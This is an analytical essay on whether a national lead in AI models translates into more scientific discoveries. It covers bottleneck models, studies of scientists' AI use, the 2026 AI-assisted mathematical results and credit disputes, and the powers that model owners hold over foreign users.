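A lead in AI matters to science only if better models bring more discoveries (premise 3). The gain depends on the field. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, where reasoning is most of the work and checking results takes little effort, a model that works twice as fast can nearly double the speed of research. In fields where researchers must wait for experiments, clinical trials or new data, the same improvement may speed up research by only about 5%. Studies of scientists' output haven't yet shown that better models cause more discoveries, but most of their data predates the current generation of models.

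### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI does a share f of the work in a research project k times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1−f) for the unchanged part plus f/k for the part that AI speeds up. The speed of the whole project therefore rises by a factor of

1 / ((1−f) + f/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole system runs when one part of it improves.

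Suppose a drug project takes ten years, five for reading, design and analysis and five for trials. A model that does the first half ten times as fast shortens the project to 5.5 years. A model twice as fast as that shortens it to 5.25 years, saving only three more months. If a mathematical project takes 100 days, 99 of them spent on reasoning, the first model shortens it to just under 11 days and the second to about 6.

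| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | Speed with k = 10 | Speed with k = 20 | Gain from the better model | Limit with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 5% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.90 | 31% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 16.81 | 83% | 100 |

A small lead can therefore matter a great deal in one field and very little in another. The American lead is about 7.5 months. As a rough illustration, if k, the factor by which AI speeds up the work it can help with, grows as fast as the length of the tasks AI can do, it doubles about every four months, and the leader's k would be about 3.7 times the follower's. If the follower's k were 10, the leader's scientists would work 7% faster than the follower's where AI helps with half the work (f = 0.5), 53% faster at f = 0.9 and almost three times as fast at f = 0.99.

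When f is low, a laboratory gains more from using AI in more of its work than from getting a better model. With k at 10, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 makes research 20% faster, about four times the gain from doubling k instead.

### What happens when money can move?

The formula assumes that a laboratory keeps dividing its resources the same way. The economist Benjamin Jones drops this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget pays people or machines to do many tasks. When AI makes some tasks cheap, the laboratory moves money to those that are still slow.

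A parameter called θ sets how much the weakest tasks hold back the whole, with lower values giving them more weight. At θ = 1, the result is an ordinary average, so strong performance on one task can make up for failure at another. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which makes the result a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law. He bases this partly on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ at about −1 for the median field among hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

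If f is the share of spending that goes on tasks AI can do, moving money raises the gain from doubling k to about 16% at f = 0.5 and 95% at f = 0.99. The difference between fields is smaller than in the simple formula but still large. But money can't always remove a bottleneck. For example, a larger budget won't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years to see whether the drug works.

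Jones also calculates how much extremely capable AI could speed up progress. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If AI made all of that third infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of it, because the other half went on things like buildings, telescopes and materials, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

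Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. If machines were infinitely productive, progress would be at most 4 times as fast with AI doing a quarter of researchers' current tasks, and at most 225 times as fast with AI doing 90%. Progress cannot become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of those tasks, however productive the machines are. To reach that speed, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as today if AI did 60% of the tasks, and about 10 times as productive if it did 80%.

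Huge improvements in research tools have sometimes had modest effects. Jones writes that inverting one large matrix for a regression would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It made one step of drug design enormously faster, but the other steps remained.

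### Which fields have the most to gain?

Jones expects very capable AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), a set of slides for an economics conference, attributes the difference to how each field tests its ideas. Almost every stage of software development happens on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle from idea to test thousands of times, but a new drug or chip needs a physical test.

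When answers are easy to check, a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works, and its developers can train it on problems whose answers a computer can mark. Both are possible in much of mathematics, where AI helped to settle several famous open questions in 2026. The formula may even understate the value of a lead there, because a weaker model might never find a difficult proof, rather than just take twice as long. The leader would then be the only one able to make some discoveries until the follower's models caught up.

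A lack of data holds some fields back. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and scientists in a field without such a collection have to build one first. Hao, Xu and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that natural scientists use AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data. A topic's funding and past influence made almost no difference.

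Few projects fit entirely into one group. A biologist may spend months writing code and analysing old results before starting an experiment, and a mathematician still has to decide which question is worth answering. So the value of f varies between projects as well as fields, and nobody has measured it across science.

### The MIT study of American and Chinese papers

*Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the most direct comparison of how the two countries use AI in science. It covers publications from 2012 to 2024 and tracks *foundation models*, which are large pretrained models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. These include language models such as GPT-4 and models that analyse images or proteins.

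The group's database links 1,629 foundation models to 522,248 papers that cite them. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about all countries, describes how the database was built. The researchers collected 1.4 million citations of these models, along with the surrounding sentences, and had a language model classify each citation as a background mention, use of the foundation model as it was, or customisation by training it further on the scientists' own data. They counted both use and customisation as adoption.

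This method avoids counting every citation as a use, which would have overstated adoption in the past five years by 160%. The researchers also corrected for the language model's mistakes, which would have overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%.

The four facts are as follows:

1. The United States and China together accounted for about 53% of all recorded adoptions over the last five years. Their totals for the period were similar, but China was well ahead in 2024.
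2. China led in both ordinary use and customisation, although customising a model often takes considerable data, expertise and compute.
3. American papers have used larger models every year since 2021. By 2024 their models were on average 2.2 times as large as those in Chinese papers.
4. American papers that used foundation models had more scientific impact. Papers with larger models generally received more citations and appeared in more influential journals, but American papers also did better than Chinese ones that used models of similar size.

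Supporters of premise 3 can point out that although China used AI more, America used bigger models and American papers had more impact. The companion paper measures the link between model size and impact for science as a whole since 2020. Using a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers set during training) was associated with about 1.2 times as many citations. It was also associated with publication in a journal whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, was 0.9 higher.

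But larger models may not have caused the difference. Trišović and colleagues controlled only for the year and the field, and they call the evidence "suggestive". A rich laboratory can afford both larger models and better scientists, equipment and data, so its papers would probably get more citations whatever model it used. Papers may also have attracted attention because they used large language models, which were fashionable. And citations measure how much other scientists notice a paper, which is only loosely related to whether it contains an important discovery.

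The fourth fact, that American papers have more impact than Chinese papers even when the models are the same size, means that something other than size must explain part of the gap. The link between model size and citations is also too weak to explain much of the gap. Even if the link were entirely causal, a model 2.2 times as large would bring only about 6% more citations.

The age of the models is a bigger problem for the rental argument. In every field, scientists typically used models at least three years old, with an average age of 3.3 years in chemistry and 6 years in physics. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and vision models accounted for 62% of all use since the data began. A seven-month lead at the frontier made no difference to a physicist using a six-year-old image classifier.

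This may be changing quickly. Scientists' use of closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open ones. The data ends in 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and leaves out uses that scientists didn't cite, such as asking a chatbot to fix code. Trišović and colleagues regard the preference for old, small models as a missed opportunity. Their figures show that scientists had not been using the best models, but not what those models would have done for them.

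### Do scientists who use AI discover more?

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. Their study covered 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that relied on AI methods.

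Scientists who used AI still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared them with scientists whose early careers were similar, though ambitious or well-supported scientists may still be more likely to take up AI. Science as a whole seemed to benefit less than individual scientists did. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI has tended to automate established fields instead of opening new ones. Most of their evidence concerns older machine learning, and their look at language models was only preliminary.

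*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers used a program to search the abstracts for signs of AI writing, and treated each author's first detected paper as the point when that author adopted a language model. Authors' output rose after adoption by 36% in a repository that covers mathematics, physics and computer science, by 53% in biology and by 60% in the social sciences.

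These increases may not be real. Someone who posts five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to find AI writing instead of one. The method therefore tends to place "adoption" in an author's busiest months, so output appears to jump. According to a summary by RITM, a research centre at Paris-Saclay University, Bergeaud, Bosquet and Renault tested this in a reply and found the same pattern when they assigned adoption at random, when they replaced signs of AI with neutral keywords, and when they used data from before ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues had themselves written that they could not establish cause and effect.

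A second result in the same study is a reason not to count papers at all. Among papers written without AI, those in more complex language were more likely to pass peer review, but the reverse was true among AI-assisted papers. Language models had made it easy to write impressive prose about weak research.

Randomised trials are better at showing cause and effect, but there are few of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports one run from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks in virology and let some use language models while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% (four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those without it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It is also weak evidence about experienced scientists or the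 models of late 2026. Still, models that did well on written biology tests gave these beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory.

All these studies compare scientists who use AI with scientists who don't. Premise 3 is about the difference between the best model and the next best, and only the MIT work comes close to measuring that.

### The case for compressing decades of science

The optimists expect far more than these studies have found. In *AI-for-Science*, a newsletter article for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Stewart and Maykish imagine a scientific revolution in which breakthroughs occur "not in decades, but in days". They warn that China could otherwise define the frontier of advanced research, and cite ScienceOne, an AI model for science from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a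 brilliant model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also recognizes bottlenecks, and Jones takes from him both the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and the question of what holds progress back once intelligence is plentiful.

The best argument for the optimists is that f is not fixed. Besides doing its present tasks faster, a better model can take on tasks that earlier models couldn't do, such as planning experiments, running laboratory robots or replacing some physical tests with simulations. If a new model raised f from 0.5 to 0.9, research would go almost three times as fast as before, even with k unchanged at 10. A country that got such a model first would have a real advantage in experimental science too.

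A better model can also make the slow part of the work more productive. Suppose one in ten candidate drugs passes its trials, and a better model chooses candidates well enough that two in ten pass. The same number of trials, at the same speed, then yields twice as many drugs. The formula leaves out this gain because it treats the slow part as fixed.

Scientists also compete to be first. If two laboratories start the ten-year drug project together, each using a different one of the two models, they finish three months apart, and the earlier one may get the patent and most of the credit. A 5% speed advantage could then bring far more than 5% of the discoveries. This effect is strongest when rivals start at the same time with the same idea, and weaker when one laboratory is years ahead for other reasons.

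Economists who study *weak links*, tasks that hold back everything else, expect the gains to take much longer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the American economy. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, it finds that AI may bring explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years.

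*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, adds that people will still face barriers to putting new ideas to use. Economic growth isn't the same as discovery, so science could surge long before growth does.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. The timing of automation matters as well. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak, notes in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. In the formula, the two sides disagree mainly about how soon f will approach 1. The mathematical results of 2026 support the optimists on reasoning, but provide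 little evidence about how soon AI can replace a clinical trial.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on open-ended research

Open-ended tasks may be another obstacle, besides physical experiments. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The result of a verifiable task, such as a proof or a faster program, is easy to check. In an open-ended task, the researcher must also choose the question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. If AI is weak at these things, f will stay well below 1 even in fields where all the work happens on a computer.

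All three also worked on the main evidence for this view, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026). The team gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers about AI that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a major conference.

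The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the human authors' but discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tried on one of the two questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

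Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Other AI systems have had papers accepted through blind review, including one at a major language-research conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reply that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and that conference reviewing is inconsistent. Two committees at one conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the experiment, so its result may be out of date. Even if a scientist still has to choose the questions, an agent that does all the engineering would save a great deal of time.

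Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Their position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay compared AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as "normal" technologies even though they changed society enormously. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do. They criticise AI executives who expect a century of progress within a few years for ignoring this.

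Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. Their example is medicine, where one side says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and the other replies that clinical trials take years. They accept the reply but ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance through computer simulation or different regulation. In the ten-year drug project above, replacing the first model with one twice as fast saves three months, while keeping the first model and halving the length of the trials saves two and a half years.

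## Do discoveries go to a model's owner or to its users?

In 2026, both the owners of AI models and the people who rented them made discoveries with AI, contrary to premise 4, which is that discoveries go to the owner of the best model and not to the people who rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics, several with models that nobody else could use. University researchers and amateurs solved other long-standing problems with models they rented. The owners' advantage was greatest on problems that a new model can solve within days, because they could try those first. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and little of it concerns scientists who rent from a rival country.

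### Who solved what

| Result (2026) | Model | Public at the time? | Who directed the work | Employer and country | Who got the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | Internal OpenAI model | No | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI, US | The model |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved (July) | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Levent Alpöge | Anthropic and Harvard, US | Alpöge, using Fable 5 |
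| Breakdown of the Euler equations under an outside force (September) | Claude and OpenAI's Codex | Codex yes, Claude unclear | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Anthropic and New York University, US | Both mathematicians |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations (September) | Internal OpenAI model | No | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI, US | OpenAI and its system |
| Dozens of historical ciphers (autumn) | GPT-6 Astra and other general models | Yes | Members of the public | Various | The people who solved them |
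| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | Claude | Unclear | Alpöge | Anthropic, US | Alpöge and Claude |
| Linear-time algorithm for spanning trees (November) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, from that month | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song | Universities, mainly US | The three authors, who credit AI with the main ideas |
| QIP(2) = PSPACE (November) | Unclear | Unclear | Yupan Liu | Unclear | Liu |
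| Invariant subspace problem settled (December) | Internal Claude model | No | Anthropic researchers | Anthropic, US | Claude |

### What the owners solved

OpenAI (2026) tested a new reasoning model on a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including the unit distance problem, which the model answered. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

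The Navier–Stokes result shows how much an owner can do in a few days. These equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved it:

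1. On 28 August OpenAI started training a new model. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the unfinished model to work on all the open ones.
2. They also gave it easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down.
3. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on.
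4. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found the answer. Checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

OpenAI told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Few mathematicians could spend that much on one problem, even if they had the model. The Euler result cost much less, and a well-funded research group could have paid for it, because running 100 agents costs about a hundredth as much per hour as running 10,000.

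In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop" (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem by showing that not every transformation of a certain kind leaves some smaller part of an infinite-dimensional space in place. Go Check Yourself reran the computer proof with three separate checking programs, and the proof passed all three (2026, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*).

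These cases support premise 4. Each new model makes some problems solvable, and whoever runs it first can solve them first. This head start matters more for short projects than for long ones. Suppose an owner has a model to itself for two months, a little longer than Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement. The owner could complete about sixteen 88-hour projects one after another, or many more in parallel. But two months is about 3% of a five-year clinical trial, so a renter whose project needs one starts only slightly behind.

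### What outsiders solved

A model's owner can't try every problem, so its users can make major discoveries first. On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The researchers were customers of OpenAI, which had GPT-6.2 Astra before they did and could have looked for the algorithm first.

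The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the algorithm in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and says that using AI in this way has become standard in his field. In another post that month, he discussed Liu's theorem, which concerns what a quantum computer can verify by exchanging two messages with an untrusted but all-powerful machine. Aaronson wrote that the theorem would have been a top result of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared. When major results arrive this often, each one adds less to a country's lead.

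The historical ciphers show that people with a public model and an interest in old letters can solve useful problems that are too obscure for an AI company to look for. *'Mixed feelings'* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reported that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

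### One mathematician at Anthropic

Levent Alpöge's results are harder to classify because he works for a model's owner but did not always need an owner's access. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Anyone who paid for Fable 5 could have tried the same thing.

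In August Alpöge and Buckmaster found their result on the Euler equations. That month Alpöge also announced, in a paper written with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which means roughly that complex numbers can serve as coordinates on it. On 20 November he and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's, and the same day he released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

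Alpöge was therefore involved in five of the year's best-known results. This suggests that an owner's advantage comes partly from the people it hires, although Alpöge may also have had better models or more computing power than an outsider could get. Reports of the Riemann proof identify the model only as "Claude", so it is unclear whether outsiders could have used the same version.

His employer also had some influence over when he announced the proof. According to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge made the discovery late on a Sunday, just before Anthropic's stock market debut, and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. He published that Friday, the day after the company's shares began trading.

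### How far these cases can be trusted

The table lists famous results, which probably makes owners look stronger than they are. AI companies have good reason to work on famous problems because solving one brings excellent publicity. A scientist who uses a rented model for part of an ordinary paper attracts little attention, though thousands of such papers might matter more in total. No one outside the companies knows how many problems they tried and failed to solve, so their success rate can't be compared with that of outsiders.

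Almost all the results are also mathematical, and an owner can do mathematics with computers alone. Anthropic's other prominent discovery of the summer was close to mathematics too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

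Other sciences need things that an AI company may not have, such as patients, telescopes or years of unpublished measurements. Scientists who have them can rent a model and still control the most important part of the work. In a February roundup of AI in science, Anthropic (2026) describes a theoretical physics paper that gives this idea some support. People posed the problem, and a model simplified and generalised their formula. According to the roundup, the physics would have been interesting even without the simpler formula. But the paper needed no laboratory, so it is weak evidence about experimental science.

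### What a renter reveals

Scientists who rent a model also show their work to its owner, which might use what it learns. Buckmaster feared this had happened to him. He had been paying OpenAI for Codex out of his research funds, and he and Alpöge put their drafts into it throughout their project on fluid equations. In early September OpenAI solved a closely related and more famous problem within days.

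Scientific American reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI about this. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told him that the model had not looked up user data. Buckmaster says Bubeck would not tell him whether such data had been used in training. In a statement, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. It also says the proofs differ significantly. Alpöge and Buckmaster's Euler result requires an outside force on the fluid, while OpenAI's does not.

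This shows that scientists who use a model on its owner's computers have to take the owner's word that it isn't taking their ideas, though it doesn't show that OpenAI took anyone's. Buckmaster could at least complain about an American company in the American press. An American scientist with the same complaint about a Chinese company might have no good way to investigate it, and the Chinese state could have an interest in the answer. Scientists could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

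### Foreign scientists who already rent American models

If China owned the best model, American scientists would be in roughly the same position as foreign scientists today. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, used American models to study the Riemann proof as soon as it appeared. The proof came as 175,187 files of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes how he ran Anthropic's coding agent on his university's servers to check all the files and finished by the next day.

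A day after that, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide still leaves thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein was explaining someone else's discovery, but he lost almost no time by using models he did not own.

Chinese and Russian scientists are a closer parallel, because they use models from a rival country. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in either country. To detect its use, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve", and ran it on abstracts from three large preprint collections. By August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of the papers, and use was higher in countries without legal access than elsewhere.

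The difference appeared before any major legal chatbot was widely available in China, so Chinese chatbots do not explain it. Weak English might explain part of it, since scientists who find English difficult have more reason to ask for help. But when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, they still found more chatbot use in the countries with restrictions.

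The study shows that a ban can fail to keep scientists away from a model. Its method detects polished prose, so it does not show that the scientists made discoveries with the model. Papers written with ChatGPT got more views and downloads, but they did not get more citations or appear in better journals. Early ChatGPT was also easy to reach from abroad, and an owner that wanted to exclude foreigners could do much more to block them.

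The MIT FutureTech study also found heavy use of AI models in China, though most of the models it recorded were small and old. Foreign scientists clearly use other people's models a lot, but apart from some of the ciphers and perhaps Liu's theorem, none of the results in the table came mainly from outside the United States. Supporters of premise 4 could take this as evidence that ownership matters, but it could equally reflect the strength of American universities, or the fact that Alpöge and the companies' other mathematicians live in the United States. The spanning-tree researchers succeeded without the access a model's owner has, so there is no obvious reason why a group in Paris or Tokyo could not do the same.

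### Who gets the credit when a model has the ideas?

When a model supplies the main ideas, it is harder to say who made a discovery and who directed the work. Mathematicians have not agreed on a rule for deciding this.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Rubinstein credits both. Anthropic credits the invariant subspace result to Claude and says its researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The spanning-tree paper lists Khanna, Putterman and Song as its authors, but they wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

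These choices affect premise 4. An American who makes a discovery with a Chinese model adds to American leadership if the user gets the credit, but the discovery may count as China's if the model gets it. So far, people who rent models have put their own names on the results, while companies have tended to credit the models they keep to themselves. Under these customs, a model's owner does not get the credit for discoveries made by people who rent it.

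The customs may not last if asking a question becomes the only human contribution. In August an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude did not solve the problem but found a related result along the way, wrote it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another of the company's mathematicians, Ralph Furman, then had to work out what was new. The employee does not seem to have directed this research the way a professor directs a laboratory. If most discoveries came about like this, the model's owner would have a stronger claim to them than its user.

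For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, divided the agents into groups and decided which ideas to pass on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* therefore describes the agents as working under the direction of the company's mathematicians. OpenAI recognised that Alpöge and Buckmaster had priority on their Euler result, but the two sides still disagree about their private talks over credit. In The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work but apologises for one remark.

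People who laid the groundwork for a discovery can also lose out. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge took the basic idea for their results from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing similar breakdowns with rougher forces. He and Alpöge used AI to extend that programme to smooth forces. If a model can finish such a programme in weeks, good mathematicians in a country without a frontier model may do the early work and then see someone else announce the final result.

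Even a correct proof can leave much for others to do. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called Alpöge's paper on the six-dimensional sphere "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that reaching "a place of real understanding" of it would be slow and difficult. Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier. If Masullo's proof is correct, mathematicians may learn more from it than from Alpöge's, even though Alpöge was the first to announce a proof.

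After OpenAI published the unit distance proof, outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain it and set it in context. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". Will Sawin of Princeton then strengthened the result by showing that δ can be 0.014, a value the model's proof had not given.

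## What can a model's owner withhold from foreign users?

The owner of a rented model can refuse foreigners access, release new models to them late, raise their prices, limit what the model will do for them, and read what they ask. In 2026 American AI companies and the US government used all of these powers except raising prices, mostly citing security. Late release shifts the most discoveries towards the owner, but only until someone else has an equally good model. Scientists who download an open-weight model escape most of the owner's control. China's best-known models are open-weight, but Beijing and several Chinese companies have started to set conditions on releasing the weights of the strongest ones.

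### Refusing access

A rented model runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can close a customer's account at any moment. The customer keeps the answers it already has but can't get any more.

In the most dramatic case so far, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

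The government's letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It wrote that the demonstration it saw had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it at once. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export-control law fits such an order. It notes that in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

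American scientists lost access to the models along with everyone else. An owner that checked users' nationality could have cut off only foreigners. A Chinese company would probably be less free than Anthropic to criticise such an order in public.

Companies also turn customers away by choice. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't sell its models. A Chinese company could apply the same rule to American-owned companies.

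Scientists who lose access to a model lose the advantage it had over the next best one they can use. In June Anthropic's other models kept working, so its customers could go back to older ones such as Opus 4.8. If China led by three months and shut Americans out, American scientists would have to use models as good as China's were three months earlier. The disruption would be worse for a laboratory that had built its software around a single supplier, so keeping a second one ready is an obvious precaution. Some scientists would also get around the ban, as many did with early ChatGPT.

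### Releasing late

An owner always has a new model before its customers do, and it can make some of them wait longer than others. In the summer of 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a "voluntary" system in which developers can ask the government to review unreleased models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks the government had used this system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Foreign users therefore can't tell how long the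 next delay will be.

A made-up example shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose a new model makes 200 problems solvable, and its owner solves 20 a month before releasing it three months later. The owner takes 60 of them, or 30%. In general, its share is the monthly pace times the delay, divided by the number of problems, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Problems the owner solves each month | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
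|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 20 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 60 | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The owner keeps working after release. If it still solves 20 problems a month while everyone else together solves 60, it also gets a quarter of the remaining 140, for a total of 95, or 47.5%. Without any delay it would have solved a quarter of all 200, or 50, so a three-month delay nearly doubles its share.

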